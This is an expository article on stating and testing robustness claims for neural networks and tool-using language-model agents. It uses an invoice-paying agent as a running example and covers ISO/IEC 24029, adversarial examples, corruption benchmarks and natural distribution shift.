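# Assessing the robustness of neural networks and of language-model systems that use tools

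## What a robustness claim says

Assessing robustness means finding out whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. For neural networks, this became a large field after 2013, when researchers showed that image classifiers with excellent test scores would change their answers after barely visible alterations to a picture. Many of the systems assessed today are language models that read e-mail, query databases and spend money, so "robust" now has to cover actions such as bank transfers as well as image labels.

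### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic whose constants are set during training, and returns another list of numbers. In an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is one score per category. The predicted label is the category with the highest score. A classifier *f* therefore maps an input *x* to one of *k* labels.

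A language model is a network of this kind that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Because of this sampling, the same request can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software takes the top-scoring token. Even then the output isn't fully repeatable, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way busy servers batch requests can change which of two closely scored tokens ranks first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and models that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others.

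A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names a function and gives its arguments. Outside software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a language model that makes such calls in a loop, where each result affects the next action.

One example is an agent that pays invoices for a mid-sized wholesaler. It has four tools, which read messages and attachments in the accounts mailbox, look up a supplier's record (including the approved bank account and open orders), make bank transfers, and hand cases to staff. The agent must never send money to an account missing from the supplier's record, pay more than €5,000 on an invoice without a person's approval, or pay the same invoice twice. Its input includes the e-mail that started the job and everything the tools return.

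### The four parts of a claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the literature and a survey of practitioners, defines a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated behaviour, under specified conditions, according to stated acceptance criteria. "The invoice agent is robust" can't be checked because it names a system but gives no behaviour, conditions or criteria. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on failed defences for image classifiers, contains a good short example of a full claim, which is 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the model. The system is the defended classifier, the behaviour is giving the correct label, the conditions are the pixel bound and the attacker's access, and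 the criterion is 90%.

For the invoice agent a claim might run as follows. Version 3 of the agent, with its present instructions and its four tools, sends money only to accounts on the supplier's record, when suppliers reword their invoices or change the layout, in at least 9,990 of 10,000 test cases. Take away any part and the test collapses:

- Without the system, nobody knows whether last month's results still apply after the vendor swaps the underlying model.
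- Without the behaviour, a tester who sees the agent hand an ordinary invoice to a clerk can't say whether it passed.
- Without the conditions, the vendor can wave away every failure as out of scope, or a critic can refute the claim by feeding in gibberish.
- Without the criterion, seven wrong payments in 10,000 support whatever conclusion the reader prefers.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without stated conditions is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. The conditions also determine which attacks refute the claim. If a defence is said to withstand changes up to a given size, a successful attack with some other kind of change is useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the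 ISO standards define robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". That definition can name a quality, but it can't serve as a claim because it sets no limits on the conditions.

Stating the conditions usually means defining a domain and then a perturbation set. The domain is the set of inputs that the system is meant to handle, described by bounded attributes. For example, it might be invoices of at most ten pages, in English or German, with amounts in euros. A perturbation is a defined change to an input or to the operating conditions, and the perturbation set of an input contains all the changed versions that the claim covers.

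### Three readings of "robust"

Robustness to random noise and robustness to deliberately chosen changes are different properties, as the experiment that launched the field showed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image *x* that would make a classifier *f* output a label of their choosing. They wanted the shortest *r* for which *f*(*x* + *r*) was that label and every pixel stayed in its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. For every network and sample they studied, they found a misclassified image very close to the original, which they called an adversarial example. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which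 made the digits hardly readable.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues also used a similar gradient-based search against several widely used classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). Carlini and colleagues trace research on hostile inputs back to 2004. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that plain linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause. Work on the phenomenon continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

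The 0% comes from a search for the worst change, the 51% from an average over random ones. Here is the worst case as a formula, with *D* for the distribution of test inputs *x* and right answers *y*, *S*(*x*) for the perturbation set, and **1** for a function that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

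Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the system is right for every perturbation in the set. Here, the minimum over perturbations is inside the average over inputs, so the adversary can choose a different change for each input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives a version with the minimum outside the average. Taken literally, that version describes an adversary who must use the same change on all inputs. This adversary is much weaker, and a system will never score lower against it.

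Their own interest was in the average. Let *C* be a collection of ordinary corruptions such as fog, blur or compression, weighted by how often they occur:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

A robustness claim can report accuracy on data that differ from the development data, a difference known as distribution shift. This accuracy falls when failures are frequent but barely changes when they are rare.

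The third reading fixes an undesirable event and asks how probable it is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a property function *s* that reaches zero or more exactly when the system violates the property, together with a declared distribution *p* of inputs:

$$\Pr_{X\sim p}\big(s(X)\ge 0\big)=\int \mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge 0\}\,p(x)\,dx$$

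For the invoice agent, *s* could be the amount sent to unlisted accounts minus one cent. The claim then puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent sends any money to those accounts. Webb and colleagues equate a value of exactly zero with formal verification, which seems slightly too strong because the integral doesn't count violations on inputs to which *p* gives no weight.

The second and third readings are mathematically similar, because one minus an average accuracy is a failure probability, but they have different uses. An average over corruptions is mostly used to compare systems on a shared test set. A failure probability describes how likely a failure is in a particular deployment, usually a failure so rare that ordinary sampling would miss it, and its validity depends on the declared distribution.

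The readings can diverge widely. Suppose there are 1,000 test invoices, each with 100 wordings. Agent A handles 900 invoices correctly in every wording and gets exactly one odd wording wrong on each of the other 100. Agent B gets 40 invoices wrong in every wording and the rest right in every wording. Under the declared distribution, suppliers use the odd wording once in 10,000 invoices.

| Reading | Required | Agent A | Agent B |
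|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every wording | at least 95% | 90% (fails) | 96% (passes) |
| Right on average, all wordings weighted equally | at least 99% | 99.9% (passes) | 96% (fails) |
| Failure probability under the declared distribution | at most 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (passes) | 1 in 25 (fails) |

Each vendor could advertise its product as robust. A's pass in the last row also depends on how common the odd wording is. If it is as common as the other wordings, A's failure probability rises to 1 in 1,000 and A fails.

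With a real agent, *f*(*x*′) may differ from run to run. The **1** in the formulas then has to become a probability over repeated runs, and the claim has to include how many runs the tester makes and how many may fail.

Researchers disagree about which reading to prefer. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions and that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy the stricter notions, so a network should count as robust if the property holds with probability at least 1 − ε. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, also considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary in benign settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places the probabilistic approach between the average-case approach, which is accurate but brittle, and the worst-case approach, which is robust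 but overly conservative. The best reply comes from Carlini and colleagues, and it applies even when there is no attacker. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, whereas a determined search for the worst input may find the failure.

For the invoice agent, the assumption of benign inputs holds for typing errors and new letterheads, but not for the body of an e-mail, which anybody can write. A fraudster who knows the odd wording will use it every time, so the one-in-100,000 figure will no longer predict how often the agent fails in that mailbox. The rule about bank accounts therefore needs a worst-case claim over text that outsiders control, though a failure probability may be enough for layout.

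### Accuracy, reliability, security and safety

Accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right. A system can be robust even if its accuracy is low under ordinary conditions. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under a perturbation divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent that gets 40% of tasks right both with and without the perturbation therefore scores 1. The ratio separates robustness from accuracy, but an auditor who sees only the ratio can't tell how often the agent is right.

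Reliability is usually a wider term than robustness, though Wang and colleagues note that standards disagree about which includes the other. Rabanser and colleagues use reliability to cover consistency between runs, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Across 15 models released over roughly two years, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. Their tests exclude deliberate attacks, so "robust" in their results means robust to rewording, changed data formats and faulty tools.

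Security involves an adversary. It overlaps with worst-case robustness but also covers problems such as model theft, which have nothing to do with changed inputs. Some standards try to distinguish security from robustness, but Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

Safety is about harm, and Zhao argues that it is a property of the whole system, including its fail-safes and human oversight, rather than of the model inside it. If the bank refuses every transfer above €5,000 that lacks a clerk's signature, the wholesaler is safe from unapproved large payments however erratic the agent is. Conversely, an agent that hands every invoice to staff will never break any of its three rules under any perturbation, but it is useless. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves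 well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

### When the output ought to change

Most of the formulas above compare the output with a right answer, but some common measures depend only on whether the output stayed the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich define one such measure, the probability that *f* gives the same label before and after a minor change. It suits their purpose because a slightly tilted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but such measures become a problem when a small change alters the right answer.

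Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but overly stable classifiers still output 3. They then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label on 87% of test digits as long as every pixel stayed within 0.4 of its original value. Within that bound, they created images that people read as a different digit. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images made by an automated method and 12% of those the researchers made by hand, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images whose correct label had changed.

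The worst-case formula has this weakness because it compares *f*(*x*′) with *y*, the right answer for the original input. That is harmless only if no perturbation in the set changes the right answer, and limiting a numerical distance doesn't ensure this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

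In text, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it should affect what a system does. A supplier can rewrite an entire invoice without changing what the wholesaler owes, while one different digit in the account number should stop the payment. A robustness claim about the invoice agent therefore needs two perturbation sets. The first contains rewordings and new layouts, for which the agent must still pay the same sum to the same account. The second contains altered bank details, for which the agent must withhold the payment and refer the case to a clerk.

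## The procedures in ISO/IEC 24029

Testing the invoice agent against those two perturbation sets requires choosing data, measures and pass marks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover these choices in a three-part series numbered 24029.

### Status of the three parts

Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. It sorts them into three groups, according to the contents list in the public preview of the European edition (approved by the standards body CEN in December 2023). Statistical methods compute performance figures on test data, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods use field trials, after-the-fact testing and benchmarks.

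ISO/IEC (2023) published Part 2, on formal methods, under the same title in August 2023. It is a full international standard and is sold, but its public preview includes the definitions and the clauses on domains and stability.

Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in mid-2026. ISO/IEC's draft text (2025) is dated 8 December 2025 and carries a warning that it may not be referred to as an International Standard. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, and ISO/IEC's own entry still listed it as under development in June. The published requirements may therefore differ from the December text.

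### Properties and proofs in Part 2

According to the preview of Part 2, statistics can demonstrate that a network keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. The analyst writes a mathematical model of the network, states a requirement in the same language, and applies a formal method, such as a solver, to both. The method may prove that every input in the chosen region meets the requirement, find a counterexample, or be inconclusive. A counterexample is an input that violates the requirement, such as a picture of a car that gets another label after one pixel changes. An auditor should ask how many results were inconclusive. If a tool proves the property for 600 of 1,000 test images, finds counterexamples for 100 and is inconclusive on 300, the share that has the property is between 60% and 90%.

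Most such proofs concern a local property, which covers the surroundings of one sample input. In the example in ISO/IEC's preview, a network that correctly classifies an image of a car must still do so when the image is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. The guarantee does not extend to other images in the test set. A global property holds over all possible inputs. It is easier to write down when every input number has a meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, because an analyst can state which altitudes and speeds are valid. Analysts cannot set such limits on the brightness of an individual pixel in a photograph.

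Part 2 defines four properties that an assessment can address. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. In the notation of the worst-case formula, a classifier is fully stable at *x* if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in S(x).$$

A network that is consistently wrong passes the stability test. ISO/IEC 24029 partly addresses this problem by requiring that the expected output be known in advance, and it describes stability as well suited to domains where the right answer should stay similar.

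Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes. For a numerical output *g*, such as a fraud score, a tester could require |*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)| to stay below a limit. A note under the definition states that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change is informative. This contradicts the definition and is probably a mistake. The draft of Part 3 instead defines sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, so "high sensitivity" could be praise or criticism depending on which part the writer follows.

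Relevance ranks inputs by their effect on the output. Someone testing the invoice agent would want the account number in the supplier's record to affect the output more than the one printed on the invoice. The draft of Part 3 warns that a person has to interpret these rankings one input at a time, and that generalising from them amplifies that person's bias.

Reachability describes whether an agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. ISO/IEC uses "agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal, which includes language models with tools. If *s*ₜ is the state after *t* steps and *E* is the environment's response to an action, then

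$$s_{t+1}=E\big(s_t,f(s_t)\big),$$

and the tester wants to know whether any *s*ₜ falls in the forbidden set. For the wholesaler, that set contains every state in which money has gone to an unlisted account. Reachability is the closest of the four to what an agent does, because each action changes the next input.

### Part 3's procedure, from domain to retirement

The draft of Part 3 links the assessment to the system's life cycle. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, a distinction that matters in several places below.

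The organisation starts at the inception stage by describing the domain through bounded attributes. The preview of Part 2 gives the example of a face detector that expects faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. A bounded domain can still be far too large to test exhaustively. ISO/IEC counts 8-bit colour images of a fixed size as bounded, and there are about 10⁵⁶⁶⁴ possible images at 28 by 28 pixels.

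The organisation also has to document whether it is assessing in-domain or out-of-domain robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, and out-of-domain robustness concerns data from outside it or in a different mix. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, ISO/IEC counts a poor microphone and borrowed English words as in-domain and Austrian German as out-of-domain. A change from equal numbers of men and women to 80% men is also out-of-domain, even though each voice on its own would be ordinary. The draft is not consistent on this point, since it describes robustness to distribution shift under its in-domain heading.

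The team then lists the perturbations. The draft recommends working from the top down at inception, by splitting the domain into its conditions. The wholesaler might list language, layout, scan quality and wording. During design and development, the team can also work from the bottom up, starting with problems it has observed. For example, if staff keep correcting the agent's handling of credit notes, the team adds credit notes to the list.

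Thresholds come before the assessment, with a written justification. The organisation can set them at inception or wait until development, when it has measured a baseline. It then chooses among three types of dataset:

- A common dataset is a representative collection of ordinary inputs, which the tester often changes automatically during the test. The wholesaler could take last year's invoices and add typing errors.
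- Instance-level contrastive data consists of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same invoice with and without one altered digit in the account number.
- Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and origin. German invoices and French invoices would do.

In verification and validation, the team measures each part of the domain against the threshold set for that part. It has to test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. A coffee stain and a new layout may each be harmless, but in the new layout the stain may cover the account number. The draft also recommends test data that are independent in meaning from the training data, as far as is reasonably practical. The wholesaler can't check this independence if it rents the language model from a vendor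 that doesn't disclose its training data.

Deployment can change a network's arithmetic, for example when engineers move it to a chip that stores numbers less precisely, so the draft recommends checking that the network still meets the thresholds. Once the system is running, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and test the network against the same thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk. If the network keeps learning, each update needs a test on both the old and the new data distributions. A later re-evaluation repeats the original validation and records how the network and its domain have changed. A final assessment at retirement can help whoever designs the successor.

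The monitoring clauses distinguish networks that stay unchanged from networks that learn continuously. A rented model fits neither description if its vendor replaces it. The wholesaler should treat the replacement as a new system and repeat the validation.

### Five families of measure

The draft of Part 3 groups its measures into five families.

| Family | What the tester measures | How the draft decides |
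|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in score between expected and unexpected conditions | Robust if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases that fail after a known perturbation | Robust if the failure rate is below the threshold |
| Separability | Estimated lower bound on the smallest change that alters a decision | Comparison between models only |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the network violates a property | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
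| Curvature | How strongly the surface formed by the network's outputs bends | Comparison between models only |

The separability example in the draft estimates how fast a network's output can change near a given input (its local Lipschitz constant) and converts this into a distance. Curvature analysis assumes that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input, and treats a simpler output surface as a sign of robustness. Neither measure has an obvious pass mark, so ISO/IEC recommends using both to compare models rather than as absolute assessments.

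The draft models its targeted tests on CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that edits sentences automatically. In one test, the tester swaps neighbouring letters or appends a random web address and checks that the output stays the same. In another, the tester adds a cheerful phrase to a review and checks that the model's confidence that the review is positive doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

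Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability of failures, including rare ones. Webb and colleagues' method is one example. The draft also places two measures of uncertainty in this family, Shannon entropy and Monte Carlo dropout. Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and ISO/IEC treats low entropy as a sign of greater robustness. That is doubtful because a network that approves every invoice with complete confidence has zero entropy. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network over repeated runs and measures how much the answers vary. It requires access to the network's internals, which a customer who rents a model usually lacks.

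### Two tests with invented numbers

Suppose the wholesaler is about to take on French suppliers. The agent's declared domain covers only English and German invoices, so testing it on French ones is an out-of-domain test with set-level contrastive data. The team measures the share of invoices the agent handles correctly and decides before the test that this share must not fall by 3 percentage points or more.

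The agent gets 1,940 of 2,000 ordinary invoices right (97.0%) and 1,134 of 1,200 French ones (94.5%). The drop is 2.5 points, so the agent passes. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop, allowing only for sampling error, is about 1 to 4 points, so the real drop could be over the limit. The score also counts all errors equally. If the errors on ordinary invoices were needless referrals to staff and eleven of those on French invoices were payments to the wrong account, the agent would be dangerous on French invoices even though its score hardly changed.

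For the second test, the team copies 1,000 genuine invoices and changes one digit of the account number in each copy. Each original and its copy form an instance-level pair. The agent should withhold payment on the copy and refer the case to a clerk. The draft allows this kind of test because the expected behaviour can be a changed output, and robustness can depend on handing control to a person. A pair fails if the agent pays the copy or doesn't pay the original correctly. Without the second condition, an agent that referred every invoice to a clerk would score perfectly. The agent passes the test if fewer than 0.5% of the pairs fail.

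Four pairs fail, a measured rate of 0.4%, so under the draft's rule the agent "shall be considered robust" along this property. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.9% would produce four or fewer failures in about one such test in twenty. The draft's pass rules compare the measured figure with the threshold and don't require a minimum number of cases or a margin for sampling error. A more careful team would require the upper end of a confidence interval to lie below 0.5%, and this agent would then fail.

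### Objections to the draft

Part 3 contains no numerical thresholds. Each organisation chooses its own based on the task, the context and good practice, so if two vendors test the same agent on the same invoices, one may report a pass and the other a failure.

There is a good case for letting each organisation set its own threshold, because the series covers neural networks of every kind. A failure rate of 1% would be excellent for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but at that rate an agent that makes 50,000 payments a year would get 500 of them wrong. The organisation, its customers or a sector regulator know how serious a failure would be, but a committee writing for all industries doesn't. A universal threshold would probably be too lax for payments or impossible to meet in speech recognition. The organisation must also set its threshold in advance and justify it in writing, so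 outsiders can dispute both the number and the reasons for it.

The case for leaving the threshold open is weaker when a team sets it after measuring a baseline. A team that knows its agent fails 0.4% of the time can choose 0.5% and write the justification afterwards. Measuring first is sometimes reasonable, since nobody can guess in advance how well a new kind of system will do, but an auditor should then ask for the date of the baseline and for a threshold based on the consequences of failure. Leaving thresholds open also doesn't justify omitting a rule on sampling error, because the same rule could apply to photographs and payments.

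The draft still defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", the phrase that Wang and colleagues noted in the ISO standards. This is much broader than anything its procedure can establish. The organisation must declare a domain and the atypical conditions of interest, and a system that passes counts as robust only for the property tested. Shortening such a result to "robust under ISO/IEC 24029-3" would leave out the property, the domain and the threshold.

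The standard covers deliberate attacks only briefly, and its clause on measuring adversarial robustness has just two sentences. The first suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The second lists some ways of producing the perturbation, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step in a direction that increases the network's error. The list also includes techniques from mechanistic interpretability, a field that mainly tries to explain what networks compute rather than attack them. The clause includes no instruction to adapt the attack to the system's defences or to report what the attacker knew and how long the search ran. A weak attack on a fragile network can therefore produce the same low misclassification rate as a strong attack on a robust one. The measure is also poorly suited to the invoice agent, because a payment isn't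 a label and there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to an e-mail.

For agents, the most serious gap concerns reachability. ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods for it only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the tester has enough sequences to cover the possibilities. This restriction is sound because a sample can miss the one sequence that leads to disaster, especially when the environment behaves unpredictably. If the invoice agent makes ten tool calls per case, it can call its four tools in 4¹⁰ different sequences, or about a million, not counting variations in the account numbers, amounts and free text.

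The restriction is right for a claim that *no* sequence ever ends in a forbidden payment, but it seems too strict for a claim about how often one happens. If testers draw 3,000 independent runs from a declared distribution of invoices and see no forbidden payment, they can put the probability of one below 0.1% at 95% confidence, however many sequences are possible. The draft itself cites work by Lee and Böhme on estimating the probability that a program reaches a particular state. Such an estimate depends on the declared distribution, so it doesn't cover deliberate fraud.

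ISO's catalogue lists two projects that relate more closely to language models, one on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and one on the quality of prompt-based systems that turn text into text. In June 2026 both were at stage 20.00, which marks the registration of a new project, and neither title mentions tools.

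## Performance under corruption, rewording and distribution shift

The wholesaler's French invoices are a distribution shift, and the standard's performance-drop test measures their effect by subtracting one score from another. From that difference alone, the wholesaler can't tell whether the score fell because French invoices are harder, because the mix of easy and hard invoices changed, or by chance. Nor can the wholesaler tell what to expect from Italian invoices. Researchers first studied these questions using photographs, so the most precise results are about images.

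### Inputs, labels and rules can all shift

Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the joint distribution of inputs *x* and right answers *y*. Shifts differ in which part of it changes:

- Covariate shift changes *p*(*x*) but not *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppliers send more photographed invoices, but the right way to handle any given invoice stays the same.
- Label shift changes *p*(*y*) but not *p*(*x* | *y*). The share of invoices that need a clerk rises from 2% to 10%, but those invoices look the way they always did.
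- Concept shift changes *p*(*y* | *x*). If the wholesaler lowers its approval limit from €5,000 to €3,000, the right answer for a €4,000 invoice changes although the invoice doesn't.

Concept shift also makes old test data unreliable, since last year's answer key still marks paying that €4,000 invoice without approval as correct. Standards use less precise terms for these shifts. Wang and colleagues found "domain change" and "dataset shift" used for the same thing, and found a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that puts differences between development and deployment data under "corruption robustness".

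A change of mix can move accuracy even if the system performs exactly as before on every kind of input. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat data as a mixture of domains such as hospitals or regions. If domain *d* makes up a share *w_d* of the inputs and the system's accuracy there is *a_d*, then

$$\text{overall accuracy}=\sum_d w_d\,a_d.$$

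One network that identifies land use from satellite images is right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. On a mix of the two, it would score 53% if 90% of the images were American and 35% if 90% were African, an 18-point drop without any change in the network or in how hard either region is. Koh and colleagues judge networks on this dataset by their accuracy in the worst region. That figure is useful because no mix of the two regions can push accuracy below 32.8%, though accuracy could be lower in a region that the test left out.

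### ImageNet-C and its error score

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and most image classifiers of the past decade learned to sort them into 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption (such as compression) to ImageNet's validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test. Networks aren't supposed to train on these corruptions, so the benchmark includes four extra types, such as simulated mud on the lens, that developers can use to check their progress.

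Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If *E* is the error rate of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Suppose a network gets 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of foggy images wrong at the five levels, and AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% wrong. The corruption error for fog is the ratio of the sums, 200/350, or 57%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. For ResNet-50, a common later network, these values range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, and the mCE is 76.7%.

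On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate is 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removes a good part of its lead. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, meaning that corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error rate than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a better mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

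The two scores can also rank networks differently. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models that match images with text, using corruptions chosen for six fields. CLIP had the lowest mCE in every field, but SigLIP did better on the relative score in medical diagnosis and manufacturing quality.

At high severity, the correct answer becomes doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity level 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object completely. Declining to classify such an image is reasonable, but a benchmark that includes the image would count this as an error.

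These 2019 results are out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model that learned its features without labels and reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for the model, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor (lower is better). Even if these scores are plain error rates and not mCEs, 19.6 is lower than ResNet-50's error on clean photographs.

### Accuracy before and after a natural shift

A synthetic shift alters existing data, for example by adding fog with software, while a natural shift uses unedited data from somewhere else. The best-known natural shift arose when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift by repeating the procedure used to build the ImageNet test set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they collected 10,000 new test photographs, now known as ImageNetV2, from the same photo-sharing site and about the same years, and gave the crowd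 workers who checked the labels the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, while sampling error was about one point. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over the years. In that case recent gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new photographs. Instead the ranking hardly changed, and the scores followed a line:

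$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%.$$

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, so they attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Small choices in cleaning the data had moved every score by more than ten points. A second team at the wholesaler that collected its own "ordinary invoices" could easily get a different baseline for the same agent.

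Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how common such lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted accuracy before and after a range of shifts. They scaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, which spreads out values crowded near 100%. An *R*² of 1 means all the points lie exactly on a line.

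| Shift | *R*² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) to a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.44 |

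Their simplified theory shows how a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space of many dimensions, centred on *μ* and −*μ* with spread *σ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ* is right with probability Φ(*θ*·*μ* / *σ*‖*θ*‖). Now let the shift multiply *μ* by *α*, multiply the spread by *γ*, and move *μ* a distance *β* in a random direction Δ. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

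In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any *θ* fixed beforehand. When Δ is random, the last term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier falls near one line with slope *α*/*γ*. If someone chooses Δ after studying *θ*, the term can be large, so falling near the line is not evidence of robustness to deliberately chosen inputs.

The theory also explains one of the exceptions. Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions, whereas real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

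The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, where the task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each network over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A new hospital therefore couldn't have used a network's test score to predict how accurate it would be on the hospital's own slides.

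WILDS can't show how often distribution shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets where performance dropped. They left out others, including reviews by different users and driving scenes in different places, because performance didn't drop appreciably.

### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, it gives a fairer yardstick than the raw drop. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a network that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop and the second is more accurate in both conditions. To separate robustness from accuracy, they fit a baseline *b* to ordinary networks and define effective robustness as the distance above it:

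$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-b\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

If ordinary networks with 80% and 90% typically fall to 70% and 80%, the first network scores +5 points and the second −4.

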